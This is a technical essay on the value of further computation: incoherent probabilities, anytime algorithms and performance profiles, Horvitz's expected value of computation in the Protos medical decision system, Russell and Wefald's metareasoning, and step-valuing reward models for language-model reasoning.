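| | Two statements, total 1.10 | Four statements, total 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss, at most one of each ticket | 0.10 | 0.16 |
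| Guaranteed loss, at most one ticket in all | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Squared distance to the nearest coherent set | 0.0050 | 0.0064 |
| Squared distance per statement | 0.0025 | 0.0016 |

The second program is more incoherent than the first by the measures in the first and third rows, and less incoherent by the other two. In the second row, the buyer may buy fractions of a ticket. Both betting measures are also distances from coherence. If the buyer can buy at most one of each ticket, the guaranteed loss equals the smallest total adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. If the buyer can buy at most one ticket in all, the loss equals the smallest amount to which the largest single adjustment can be limited while still making the probabilities coherent.

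### When moving closer to coherence helps

Reducing incoherence doesn't always improve a set of probabilities. The staff could make theirs coherent by lowering the probability of failure from 0.48 to 0.38 and keeping the other at 0.62. This removes the guaranteed betting loss, but if the woman is failing, the total squared error rises from 0.6548 to 0.7688.

Moving in a straight line towards 0.43 and 0.57 is safer. Squared error is convex, so its value at any point on a line between two others is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their values. The end of the line has a lower penalty than the start in every case, so every point along the way does too, and someone who has time for only part of the correction still gains from it. The same argument works for any convex penalty and any coherent set of probabilities that has a lower penalty in every case.

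The choice of penalty determines which coherent sets of probabilities do better. Suppose the probabilities are 0.001 for failing and 0.90 for not failing. Changing them to 0.06 and 0.94 lowers the squared error whichever outcome is true. With the logarithmic score, the change lowers the penalty if failing is the true outcome but raises it from 0.106 to 0.124 if not failing is. Levinstein reports that Bronfman and Pettigrew see this as a problem for accuracy arguments in general, since there may be no coherent alternative that is better by every legitimate score. He doubts that the objection succeeds.

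A correction that improves total accuracy can still make a particular decision worse. If the exact probability of failure is 0.48, the original report of 0.48 correctly leads the staff to ventilate. After the correction to 0.43 they would not, and the loss is 0.012. The correction improves the reported probability of no failure by more than it worsens the reported probability of failure, but the staff may only use the latter. If errors in the probability of failure matter nine times as much as errors in the probability of no failure, the nearest coherent pair becomes 0.47 and 0.53, and the staff would still ventilate.

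None of these distances accounts for why the probabilities conflict. If the program had finished calculating the 0.48 but had barely started on the 0.62, the sensible correction would be to keep 0.48 and replace 0.62 with 0.52.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss questions how much harm incoherence does. The Dutch book works only if the buyer adds up the prices of the separate tickets. He describes a way of pricing bets that some people with inconsistent probabilities could use to avoid every Dutch book. They would base the price of a bet on how confident they are that it will pay more than each possible amount. The two tickets together are certain to pay 1, so such a buyer would value the pair at 1 and refuse to pay 1.10. He concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for obeying the probability axioms, but not much.

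Even someone who wants coherent probabilities may be unable to compute them. If a logical formula combines many conditions that can each be met on their own, giving every condition a probability of 1 is coherent only if a single assignment of true and false meets them all. Checking coherence is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. An agent whose probabilities are incoherent because it ran out of time may also lack the time to find the nearest coherent ones.

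## The value of computing further when the exact answer is unknown

Utility loss compares a partial result with the exact answer, but someone deciding whether to keep computing does not have the exact answer. They have to estimate how much the result is likely to improve, what the improvement would be worth, and what would be lost by taking the extra time.

### Stopping at a known rate of improvement

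Deciding whether to keep computing is simplest when the result improves at a predictable rate. Dean and Boddy, and later Zilberstein, describe an anytime algorithm by its performance profile, a curve that gives the expected quality of the result for each running time. A programmer can draw the curve by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Horvitz adds that it can come from theoretical analysis or from the judgement of an engineer who knows the algorithm well.

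His main example is an algorithm that improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. After r seconds its result is worth 1 − e^(−kr), where a larger k means faster improvement. Each second of delay costs a fixed amount C, so the comprehensive utility is

u꜀(r) = 1 − e^(−kr) − Cr

One more second adds about ke^(−kr) to the worth of the result and C to the cost. The first amount shrinks as time passes and the second stays the same, so the total is highest when the two are equal:

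ke^(−kr*) = C, which gives r* = (1/k) ln(k/C)

These are the stopping times for an algorithm with k = 0.1:

| Cost per second, C | Stop after | Worth of the result | Cost of the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 seconds | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 16 seconds | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

If each second subtracts 0.1 or more from the total, the algorithm should not run at all, because even the first second subtracts more than it adds. Small mistakes in timing do little harm. When C is 0.01, stopping seven seconds too early lowers the total by about 0.03, and seven seconds too late by about 0.02. A rough profile may therefore be good enough.

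The choice of algorithm can also depend on C, the penalty for time. Suppose a second algorithm improves much faster but never gets beyond 0.7, and its result is worth 0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.5r)). When C is 0.01, the first algorithm is better, with a best total of 0.67 compared with 0.61 for the second. When C is 0.02, the second is better, with 0.55 compared with 0.48 for the first.

A possible deadline does not change the best time to stop either algorithm, as long as the user can take whatever result exists when it arrives. But it can change which algorithm is better to use. After five seconds, the first algorithm's result is worth 0.39 and the second's is worth 0.64, so the second is better if the deadline is likely to fall that early.

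All these calculations subtract a cost from a quality, so the two must be in the same units, but ranking partial results requires only an order. Suppose someone squares the worth of the first algorithm's results, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.9 becomes 0.81. The ranking stays the same, but with C at 0.01, the best time to stop moves from 23 seconds to 29. A user who knows only that more correct digits are better can therefore say which of two results they prefer, but not when the program should stop.

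### The expected gain from more computing

The actual gain from more computing is usually uncertain, even for an algorithm with a well-measured profile, because the profile describes average performance. Another minute of computing on a particular problem may or may not change the decision.

Horvitz therefore uses the expected value of computation (EVC). It is the expected rise in object-level utility from more computing, minus the added cost:

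EVC = E[uₒ(π′(I))] − uₒ(π(I)) − [uᵢ(r′) − uᵢ(r)]

Here E is the average over the results that the extra computing might produce, each weighted by its probability. The time spent so far is r, and r′ is the total after the extra computing. Leaving out the cost gives the gross EVC. A program should continue while some amount of further computing has a positive EVC, and otherwise act on what it has. Horvitz and colleagues credit I. J. Good with introducing this kind of control in the 1960s, before the term EVC existed, for programs that search through possible moves in a game.

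When the exact answer is a probability φ, an unfinished calculation leaves the user uncertain about φ. If the user must act at once, only the mean m of the user's beliefs about φ matters, because the expected utility of each action is linear in φ.

The expected value of perfect computation is what it would be worth to get the exact answer instantly and without cost:

EVPC = E[max over a of EU(a, φ)] − max over a of EU(a, m)

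In the first term, the user learns φ and then chooses the best action, a. In the second, the user chooses now.

This value equals the expected utility loss of acting on the current result. Call the action that is best at m a₀. Because its expected utility is a straight line, averaging EU(a₀, φ) over all the values that φ might have gives EU(a₀, m), which is the second term of the formula. Therefore

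EVPC = E[max over a of EU(a, φ) − EU(a₀, φ)]

The difference inside the brackets is L(φ, m), the loss from acting on m when the exact answer is φ. The user can't calculate the actual loss, but they can calculate its average from their beliefs about φ. That average is an upper limit on the gross EVC of any partial computation, so if it is less than the cost of the shortest useful step, the user should stop.

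### The respirator decision with bounds

Suppose the program has established that the woman's probability of respiratory failure is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the staff have no reason to favour any value in that range over another. The mean is 0.6, which is above the decision threshold of 0.46, so they will ventilate her if they act now.

They will have made the wrong choice if the exact probability is between 0.30 and 0.46, which has a chance of 0.16/0.60, or about 27 percent. The loss would then range from zero at the threshold to 0.105 at the lower bound, averaging 0.0525. Multiplying this average by the chance of a wrong choice gives an expected loss of about 0.014, which is the value of perfect computation.

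A further step of the calculation would only narrow the bounds. Horvitz deals with the case in which the width of the next interval is known but its position is not, and he assumes that it is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the current one. If the next interval is 0.2 wide, it could run from 0.3 to 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.9, or anywhere between, so its midpoint is equally likely to be any number from 0.4 to 0.8. The staff will act on that midpoint. The step gains something only if the midpoint falls below the threshold, since otherwise they will ventilate her anyway. In general, if the midpoint m′ ranges from l to u, with l below the threshold p* and the current mean above it,

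gross EVC = (1/(u − l)) × ∫ 0.65(p* − m′) dm′, taken from l to p*

Here that comes to (1/0.4) × 0.65 × 0.0615²/2, or about 0.003. Other widths give these values:

| Width of the next interval | Range of its midpoint | Chance that the decision changes | Gross EVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 4% | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 15% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 22% | 0.008 |
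| 0 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 27% | 0.014 |

Halving the width of the interval, from 0.6 to 0.3, is worth almost nothing, although it is good progress by any measure that doesn't depend on context. If the bounds were 0.5 and 0.9, both above the threshold, even the exact answer would be worth nothing.

These gains are worth having only if they outweigh the harm from waiting. Suppose each second of delay lowers the utility of ventilating her, if she is failing, by 0.001. Allowing for the resulting change in the threshold, the step that narrows the interval to 0.2 is worthwhile only if it takes less than about six seconds. The complete calculation is worthwhile if it takes less than about 29 seconds.

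The formula above comes from evaluating the integral that Horvitz gives. He also prints an evaluated version, but its symbols do not match his definitions of the four utilities. With the clinician's figures, that version gives the step a value of about 0.011 instead of 0.003.

### Where the next interval may fall

The gross EVC depends heavily on where the next interval is assumed to fall. Suppose a computation divides the range from 0.3 to 0.9 into three equal parts and finds which part contains the exact answer. It also leaves an interval 0.2 wide, but the interval now has a one-in-three chance of being 0.3 to 0.5, in which case the staff will change their decision and gain 0.04. The gross EVC is 0.013, more than four times the earlier figure and almost as much as for perfect computation.

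The two figures differ because Horvitz's assumptions are not quite consistent. As he points out, if the next interval is equally likely to fall anywhere, and the exact answer is equally likely to be anywhere inside it, the answer is more likely to be near the middle of the current range than near its ends. The probabilities form a trapezoid, flat from 0.5 to 0.7 and sloping down to zero at 0.3 and 0.9. With those probabilities, perfect computation would be worth only about 0.006, so the 0.014 and the 0.003 are based on different beliefs about the same patient. Horvitz describes his formula as an approximation that improves as the next interval narrows relative to the current one.

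The three-part computation does not have this inconsistency, since each part has a one-third chance of containing the answer if the answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. Estimating the value of a step therefore requires knowing how the algorithm produces its bounds as well as how narrow they will be.

### Bounded conditioning

*Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2013), written in 1989, describes the method that Protos uses to get its bounds. The method starts from an exact one by Judea Pearl. When more than one route connects the same two variables, the routes form a loop, which can make inference slow. Fixing the value of a suitable variable on the loop breaks it, and a set of variables that breaks every loop is called a loop cutset. Pearl's method goes through every combination of values for the cutset variables, solves the simple network that each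 combination leaves, and averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its combination.

Each variable added to the cutset multiplies the number of combinations. For ALARM, one cutset of five variables produces 108 combinations, each a separate subproblem that took between 5 and 12 seconds to solve on the computers of the time.

Bounded conditioning calculates all the weights first and then solves the subproblems in order, starting with the heaviest. An unsolved subproblem must have an answer between 0 and 1. Counting every unsolved answer as 0 gives a lower bound on the final probability, and counting every one as 1 gives an upper bound. Here is an illustration with a cutset of two yes-or-no variables, which produces four subproblems:

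| Subproblem | Weight | Probability of failure | Bounds after solving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.57 exactly |

After the second subproblem, the lower bound already exceeds the threshold of 0.46, so the staff should ventilate her whatever the last two answers are.

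The gap between the bounds always equals the total weight of the unsolved subproblems. Once the weights are known, the width of every later interval is therefore known too, though its position depends on answers still to come. Horvitz's formula needs exactly this information. Solving a subproblem with weight w and answer x raises the lower bound by wx and lowers the upper bound by w(1 − x), so his assumption about the interval's position amounts to treating every value of x as equally likely. With these weights, the second subproblem has a gross EVC of only 0.0001 once the first is solved. Under any real time pressure, the program would stop after the first and recommend ventilation, without proof that this was right.

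How fast the bounds close depends on how unequal the weights are. If all the weights are equal, solving half the subproblems closes half the gap. If the cutset has 14 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a probability of 0.8 of taking its more likely value, there are 16,384 subproblems, but the heaviest 182 (1 + 14 + 91 + 76) have half the total weight. The dissertation incorrectly gives this count as 107 in its text and 174 in a graph, but by any of these counts, about one percent of the work closes half the gap. In tests on ALARM, Horvitz and colleagues found that the gap shrank roughly exponentially, halving about every 36 seconds in a typical case.

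The method has two weaknesses. First, new observations may arrive before the program has finished with the old ones, and then the weights are known only within bounds. In one test, four observations arrived in turn, each after the program had solved 40 of the 108 subproblems for the one before. Horvitz reports that the narrowest gap the program could reach grew with each new observation. Second, the program has to calculate every weight before it can sort them. This takes one multiplication per subproblem, which is trivial for 108 subproblems but not for the more than a billion that come from a cutset of 30 yes-or-no variables.

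### How Horvitz tested Protos

Before solving each subproblem, Protos estimates the expected value of computation (EVC) of doing so. If the estimate is positive, it solves the subproblem, updates the bounds and estimates again. If not, it can check whether solving several more would be worthwhile, since several steps together may have value even when the next one alone does not. When it finds no positive value, it stops and recommends the action that is best at the midpoint of the bounds. It may also stop because both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, which proves that one action is best.

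Horvitz compared this procedure with two simpler policies. One always finishes the calculation. The other, a threshold rule, keeps computing until the bounds show which action is best, regardless of whether the wait is worthwhile. He scored each decision by the expected utility of the recommended action at the time of the recommendation, using the exact probability from a complete calculation.

The cases on ALARM concern a patient with very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause is either hypovolemia, a shortage of blood or fluid, or left-ventricular failure, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. The treatments conflict, because the first condition calls for giving fluids and the second for removing them. The second network, VentPlan, has 31 variables and produces 24 subproblems. Its cases concern a patient with severe shortness of breath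 who has either pneumonia or congestive heart failure. Each case combines one set of observations with one set of utilities and rates of decline:

| Case | When Protos stopped | Gain over finishing | Gain over the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM, first | 9 seconds, 1 of 108 subproblems | 0.06 | 0 |
| ALARM, second | 89 seconds, 11 of 108 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ALARM, third | 113 seconds | 0.02 | 0 |
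| VentPlan, first | 1 of 24 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| VentPlan, second | 25 seconds, 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0 |
| VentPlan, third | almost finished | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are cases where Protos stopped because a bound had crossed the threshold, which is also when the simpler rule would have stopped.

In the first case, finishing the computation would have taken 865 seconds. The recommendation, treatment for hypovolemia, would have been the same, but the delay would have reduced its expected utility from 0.72 to 0.66.

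The second ALARM case is more instructive because Protos recommended a treatment that the exact answer did not favour. An instant and perfect calculation would have chosen treatment for left-ventricular failure, with an expected utility of 0.23. Protos recommended treatment for hypovolemia after 89 seconds, with an expected utility of 0.21. Waiting for the calculation to finish would have lowered it to 0.18. Working back from Horvitz's utilities, the exact probability of left-ventricular failure must have been about 0.83, not far above the threshold. Roughly half of the 0.02 loss came from the delay, and the rest from choosing the worse treatment.

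For the third case, Horvitz kept the observations from the second but made left-ventricular failure more urgent by doubling the rate at which the benefit of treating it declines. Protos then computed for 113 seconds instead of 89. In the simple model with a fixed penalty per second, greater urgency always means stopping earlier, but here the decline also moves the threshold, so the decision changes from moment to moment. Horvitz writes that Protos now recommended treating left-ventricular failure, and that it did so when the upper bound on its probability crossed the threshold. These two statements conflict. If the upper bound has fallen below the threshold, the condition is too improbable to treat, and Protos should have recommended treating hypovolemia.

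Across the six cases in the table, Protos gained a total of 0.22 over finishing the calculation, and the threshold rule alone would have gained 0.17. About three-quarters of this benefit therefore came from tracking the bounds and the moving threshold, which requires no estimate of EVC. Estimating EVC increased the gain in two of the cases.

Six chosen cases can't show how often such gains would occur in practice. Horvitz defines a measure for a whole population of problems, but notes that it is harder to calculate because it requires knowing how often each kind of problem arises. He also says that he exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay, because his networks were too small to need such careful control under realistic conditions. Because the gains from stopping early come from avoiding delay, a faster computer would shrink them. The cases are good evidence that the method works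 as designed and that stopping early can be better than finishing, but weak evidence about how much a hospital would gain.

### The cost of deciding whether to compute

Estimating the EVC takes time too, and the patient gets no better while it happens. Horvitz includes this by setting aside part of the available time, r_M, for metareasoning. If the program spends r seconds in all, only r − r_M of them improve the result, but the cost of delay applies to all r:

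EVC including metareasoning = E[uₒ(π′(I)) after r − r_M seconds of computing] − uₒ(π(I)) − uᵢ(r)

For the algorithm with k = 0.1, with C at 0.01 and a reliable profile, a programmer can work out the stopping time of 23 seconds beforehand, and the total is 0.67. If the program instead pauses after every five seconds of computing to spend one second on a new estimate, the total falls to about 0.63, even if it stops at the best moment. The pauses are worthwhile only if better stopping decisions raise the total by more than 0.04 on average, for instance because the estimates reveal that this problem is much easier or harder than usual. The last estimate never improves the result, because it only makes the program stop.

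Planning before the main computation can save more time than it takes. Removing one yes-or-no variable from a loop cutset halves the number of subproblems. If a complete calculation would take 100 seconds and a search has a 40 percent chance of finding such a saving, the search saves 20 seconds on average and should take less time than that. This reasoning applies to a user who needs the complete answer, since one who will stop after two or three subproblems has much less to gain from the search.

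Deciding to make an estimate could itself require an estimate of whether making it is worthwhile, and so on without end. Horvitz's practical answer is that an extra level of reasoning makes sense when it is much simpler than the level it controls, and that one such level probably provides most of the benefit. His formula for bounds meets this condition because it takes a few multiplications, while the subproblem it evaluates takes several seconds.

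Calculating the weights takes longer than evaluating the formula, so Protos first makes a rough estimate of the value of computing, using the average weights from earlier cases. If that estimate is not positive, Protos acts at once on its current beliefs, which Horvitz compares to a reflex. Otherwise it calculates the actual weights and begins the cycle of estimating and solving.

Designers can also make the estimates in advance by studying a whole class of problems and storing simple rules, such as how long to compute when certain symptoms appear together. These rules fit each patient less closely than a fresh estimate would, but they take almost no time to apply.

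## Intermediate steps whose value depends on later steps

A program that estimates only the value of its next step, as Protos usually does, can stop too early.

### A step that cannot change the decision

Suppose again that the woman's probability of respiratory failure is between 0.3 and 0.9, so the staff will ventilate her if they act now. The next step of the calculation would narrow the interval to a width of 0.35. The new interval could run from 0.30 to 0.65, from 0.55 to 0.90, or anywhere between, so its midpoint will be between 0.475 and 0.725, which is always above the threshold of 0.46. The staff will ventilate her whatever the result, so the step's gross value is zero. Yet perfect computation would be worth about 0.014 if all the values from 0.3 to 0.9 are equally likely.

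Now add a second step, which the program can take only after the first and which narrows the interval from 0.35 to 0.10. As in Horvitz's formula, each new interval is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the previous one. If the first step leaves 0.30 to 0.65, the second can bring the midpoint as low as 0.35, and the staff would then leave her off the machine. Averaged over all the possible positions, the two steps together are worth 0.0024. If each step costs 0.001, the program has these options:

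| Plan | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|
| Act now | 0 |
| Take the first step only | −0.0010 |
| Take both steps, whatever the first one finds | 0.0004 |
| Take the first step, then the second only if it is worth its cost | 0.0010 |

Under the last plan, the program takes the second step only if the lower bound is still below about 0.38, which happens a third of the time. A program that looks only one step ahead never reaches the second step.

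### Russell and Wefald's formula

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked on this problem in the late 1980s, for programs that choose which lines of play to examine in a game. Let b be the program's current beliefs, c a possible computation, and b′ the beliefs it would lead to. If the program acts straight after c, the value of the computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[max over a of EU(a, b′)] − max over a of EU(a, b) − cost(c)

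This is Horvitz's expected value of computation, applied to a choice among many computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits Russell and Wefald with a fuller definition, in which the program performs c and then continues optimally, and the cost covers the whole sequence. The first step in the table is worth −0.0010 by the formula and 0.0010 by the fuller definition.

Finding the best way to continue can take longer than the computation itself, so Russell and Wefald made simplifying assumptions. CogSci Summaries, a collection of reading notes, lists two from their book. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the program compares single steps rather than whole sequences. Under the single-step assumption, it values each step as though it would act immediately afterwards.

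They also assumed that a computation changes the estimate for only one action. Call the action with the highest estimate α and the runner-up β, with estimates U(α) and U(β), and let x be the revised estimate after the computation. There are then two ways to gain, before subtracting the cost:

- If the computation revises α, the gain is the average of U(β) − x, counting it as zero when x is above U(β).
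- If it revises some other action, the gain is the average of x − U(α), counting it as zero when x is below U(α).

Suppose three moves in a game have estimates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. A computation that would change the second estimate to 0.35 or 0.65, with equal chances, is worth 0.025, because it has a one-half chance of putting the second move 0.05 ahead of the first. One that would change the third to 0.10 or 0.30 is worth nothing, because the move would still be far behind. With these formulas, the program spends its effort on the moves that might affect its choice.

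Formulas that value each computation separately can miss computations that are useful only together. Suppose one computation would change the estimated value of the best move from 0.60 to either 0.52 or 0.68, and another would change that of the second-best move from 0.50 to either 0.42 or 0.58. Neither computation alone can change which move the program chooses. If the program performs both, there is a one-in-four chance that the first move falls to 0.52 and the second rises to 0.58, in which case switching gains 0.06. The pair is therefore worth 0.015 before subtracting for computing time, although the formulas value each computation at zero.

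In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. It examined significantly fewer positions than its opponent and evaluated them in the same way. The assumption was therefore good enough, despite being wrong in general, to improve on a method that doesn't estimate what a computation is worth.

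### When one step ahead is enough

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, give conditions under which looking one step ahead finds the best time to stop. Estimating the value of a step must take negligible time, and once that value falls to zero or below, it must stay there at every later time and higher quality. When the penalty for delay is separate from the worth of the result, the second condition holds if further steps bring no more improvement than earlier ones and the penalty never grows more slowly as time passes. Zilberstein had already proved a similar result for very short steps.

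Horvitz's algorithm with steadily diminishing returns meets these conditions, but the calculation for the woman in intensive care does not. Its first step is worth nothing, but its second may be worth something, even though the bounds keep narrowing. Diminishing returns in precision therefore do not guarantee diminishing returns in utility. Hansen and Zilberstein mention that Protos's method, bounded conditioning, can have this problem, which is why Horvitz suggested looking several steps ahead.

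A program that looks further ahead can miss the better plan unless it takes into account that it may later decide to stop. The third plan in the table commits the program to two steps and gains 0.0004, less than half the gain from deciding after the first step whether to take the second.

### Monitoring by dynamic programming

Hansen and Zilberstein do this with dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions by starting from the last one. Their performance profile gives the probability of reaching quality q′ after a further interval Δt when the current quality is q. If U(q, t) is the utility of acting on a result of quality q at time t, the value of being in that position is

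V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt)

The first quantity is the value of stopping now. The second is the expected value of continuing for one interval and then making the best decision at every later point. The program has to stop at the final time, so V equals U there. Working backwards from that time gives V for every earlier one, along with a rule for whether to stop at each combination of quality and time.

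The work grows with the square of the number of quality levels and linearly with the number of time steps. For 20 levels and 100 time steps, that is roughly 40,000 multiplications, which a designer can do before the program runs. Since checking the quality also takes time, Hansen and Zilberstein extend the method to choose how often to check.

The rule is useful only if the program can assess how good its current result is. Approximation ratios are awkward here because they compare a result with an optimum that the program hasn't found. The length of a round trip through several cities doesn't help much by itself either. A trip of length 260 leaves a lot of room for improvement if the shortest possible trip is 100, but hardly any if it is 250. Hansen and Zilberstein suggest using a bound on the error as the measure of quality, as Horvitz does.

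They also claim that the quality of the current result is usually enough to predict further improvement. In the respirator example, the width of the interval between the bounds is not enough. The intervals from 0.30 to 0.65 and from 0.55 to 0.90 have the same width, but another step might change the decision only in the first case. The program would have to track the interval's position as well as its width, which would require a larger table. Hansen and Zilberstein's framework allows this, since the prediction can depend on any feature of the computation that the program can observe.

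### Choosing which computation to run next

A stopping rule is enough when there is only one algorithm to continue, but a game program also has to choose which move to examine. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats choosing computations and deciding when to stop as a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice brings a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The state is the list of results so far. Each computation has a reward of −c, a penalty for computing, and the reward for stopping is the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point.

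One example shows how a one-step rule fails. An agent can choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. It can simulate the second option as often as it likes. Only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters, because each success doubles the odds that the higher rate is correct and each failure halves them.

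Suppose a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's total. If the first simulation succeeds, the second option's chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the agent should choose it. One more simulation could at worst return the chance to 0.50, which would not change that choice, so the one-step rule stops. Its average net gain is 0.023. The best policy continues until successes and failures differ by two, and its average net gain is 0.032.

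This policy has no upper limit on the number of simulations. Whenever the counts are level, the next two simulations have a 4/9 chance (Hay and colleagues print 1/3) of producing one success and one failure, which puts the agent back where it began. If the counts are still level after 20 simulations, the agent has spent 0.10, more than the 0.083 that learning the true success rate would have been worth at the start. It should still continue, because it can't recover what it has spent and its prospects are the same as before the first simulation. The chance of such a long run is about 3 in 10,000.

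Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy eventually stops with probability 1, and that its average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. If the second option's success rate is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 47 when c = 0.005.

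Another theorem shows that whenever the one-step rule recommends further computation, the best policy also continues, though perhaps with a different computation. The rule can still stop too early, so a negative one-step estimate is not a safe reason to stop.

The value of examining one option can also depend on another option that the program isn't examining. In another of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. Finding out what option 1 or option 2 is worth reduces the total by 0.2 each time. If option 3 is worth 0, the program should examine option 1 first, which gives an expected total of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2. If option 3 is worth 1, it should start with option 2, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with option 1. No method that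 scores each option only on its own record and always examines the highest-scoring one can make the best choice in both cases.

Since the exact solution usually takes too much computation to find, Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which allows for any number of further computations, but only about the same action. Its estimate of a computation's value is at least as high as the one-step estimate and never above the true value. They tested it on 1,000 random problems with 25 options each, over a wide range of penalties for computation, and it did significantly better than all the other policies. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. The blinkered policy would still miss the value of the pair of computations described above, which concern different moves and could change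 the choice only together.

They also tested a related method on 9-by-9 Go, using a version of the program Pachi. Its opponent used UCT, a popular rule for choosing which moves to simulate. UCT comes from the study of slot machines, where every play on a bad machine loses money, so it tends to simulate weak-looking moves too rarely, even though simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. It also has no rule for stopping. The new method stops simulating when an upper limit on the value of another simulation falls below a set level, and saves the unused simulations for later moves.

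The new method won 64 percent of 1,000 games with 10,000 simulations per move. Luck alone can't plausibly explain that margin, but this was the best result from a range of settings tried against the same opponent, and UCT was not Pachi's strongest engine. The advantage was largest for intermediate numbers of simulations. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations were worth little later.

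### Results passed to another procedure

An intermediate result is often used only as input to another computation. Zilberstein describes a simulated robot in which a vision program maps the surroundings and a planning program then finds a route. The quality of the map is the probability that it correctly identifies each position as free or blocked. The quality of the route is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot takes following the plan.

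The planner needs a conditional performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the output for each combination of running time and input quality. The profiles of the two programs together show how to divide the available time. In Zilberstein's simplest case, the programs have qualities 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t) after t seconds, and the final quality is the sum of the two. The best division of T seconds is the one at which another moment would improve both equally, which gives the first program

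x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂T) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

A sum is a poor model of the robot, since a perfect plan based on a blank map would still score 1. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the final quality is the product of the two, so a bad map spoils any plan. The robot has ten seconds, with λ₁ = 0.5 for vision and λ₂ = 0.2 for planning:

| Seconds on vision | Quality of the map | Seconds on planning | Final quality |
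|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.32 |

The most accurate map, of quality 0.98, leads to the worst result because it leaves too little time for planning. The best map also depends on the total time. If the robot had only four seconds, it should spend about 1.75 seconds on vision and accept a map of quality 0.58.

With more components, the best division of time becomes hard to find, and Zilberstein reports that the general problem is NP-complete. But a program can still find the best division by combining the components a few at a time if no result feeds into more than one later component, better input always leads to better output, and the number of inputs to each component is bounded. If the map turns out better or worse than expected, the robot can redivide the remaining time before it starts planning.

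If a chain of programs is interrupted while the robot is still working on the map, the robot has no route. One remedy is to run the whole chain repeatedly with increasing time limits, such as one, two, four and eight seconds. If an interruption comes just before the eight-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the best finished result comes from the four-second run. The robot has taken almost four times as long as it would have with a four-second limit from the start. Zilberstein gives 4 as the theoretical worst case for this slowdown, and reports that a diagnostic system built this way was slower by a factor of only about 2.

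The right measure of an intermediate result's quality depends on what the next program needs. In *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools*, Grass and Zilberstein (1995) combine a sorting program with one that selects jobs from a list. If the jobs are in order of finishing time, the second program can fit in as many as possible by repeatedly taking the next job that starts after the last chosen one ends. Grass and Zilberstein score a partly sorted list by the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order, so a shuffled list scores about 50 percent. They tested the selection program on inputs scoring from 50 to 99 percent and found its results much less predictable when the input was poorly sorted.

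Their score can rank two lists the wrong way round for this purpose. Suppose eight jobs follow one another without overlapping, and the lists are in these orders:

List E: 8 1 2 3 4 5 6 7

List F: 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7

List E has six of its seven neighbouring pairs in the right order, and list F has only three. But the selection program takes job 8 first from list E and then has to reject all the others, because they start earlier. From list F it takes jobs 2, 4, 6 and 8. A conditional performance profile based on this score would give the average result for lists with E's score, so it couldn't distinguish E from one that leads to a much better selection.

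### Language models that reason in steps

Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, often write out a chain of reasoning before giving an answer. Each token in the chain, a word or piece of a word, takes time to produce, so developers face the same question of what an intermediate step is worth.

One approach is to train a second model to evaluate the reasoning. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the final result, from process reward models, which score each step and are usually trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. But correctness is a poor guide to a step's value, because a step that only restates the question is correct but makes no progress toward the answer.

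*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes valuing a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. If the chance is 0.30 before a step and 0.45 after it, the step is worth 0.15, even if the answer is still several steps away. This avoids the failure of the one-step rule because the chance of success depends on the later steps. For a finished chain, the step values add up to the final result (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the chance of success at the start.

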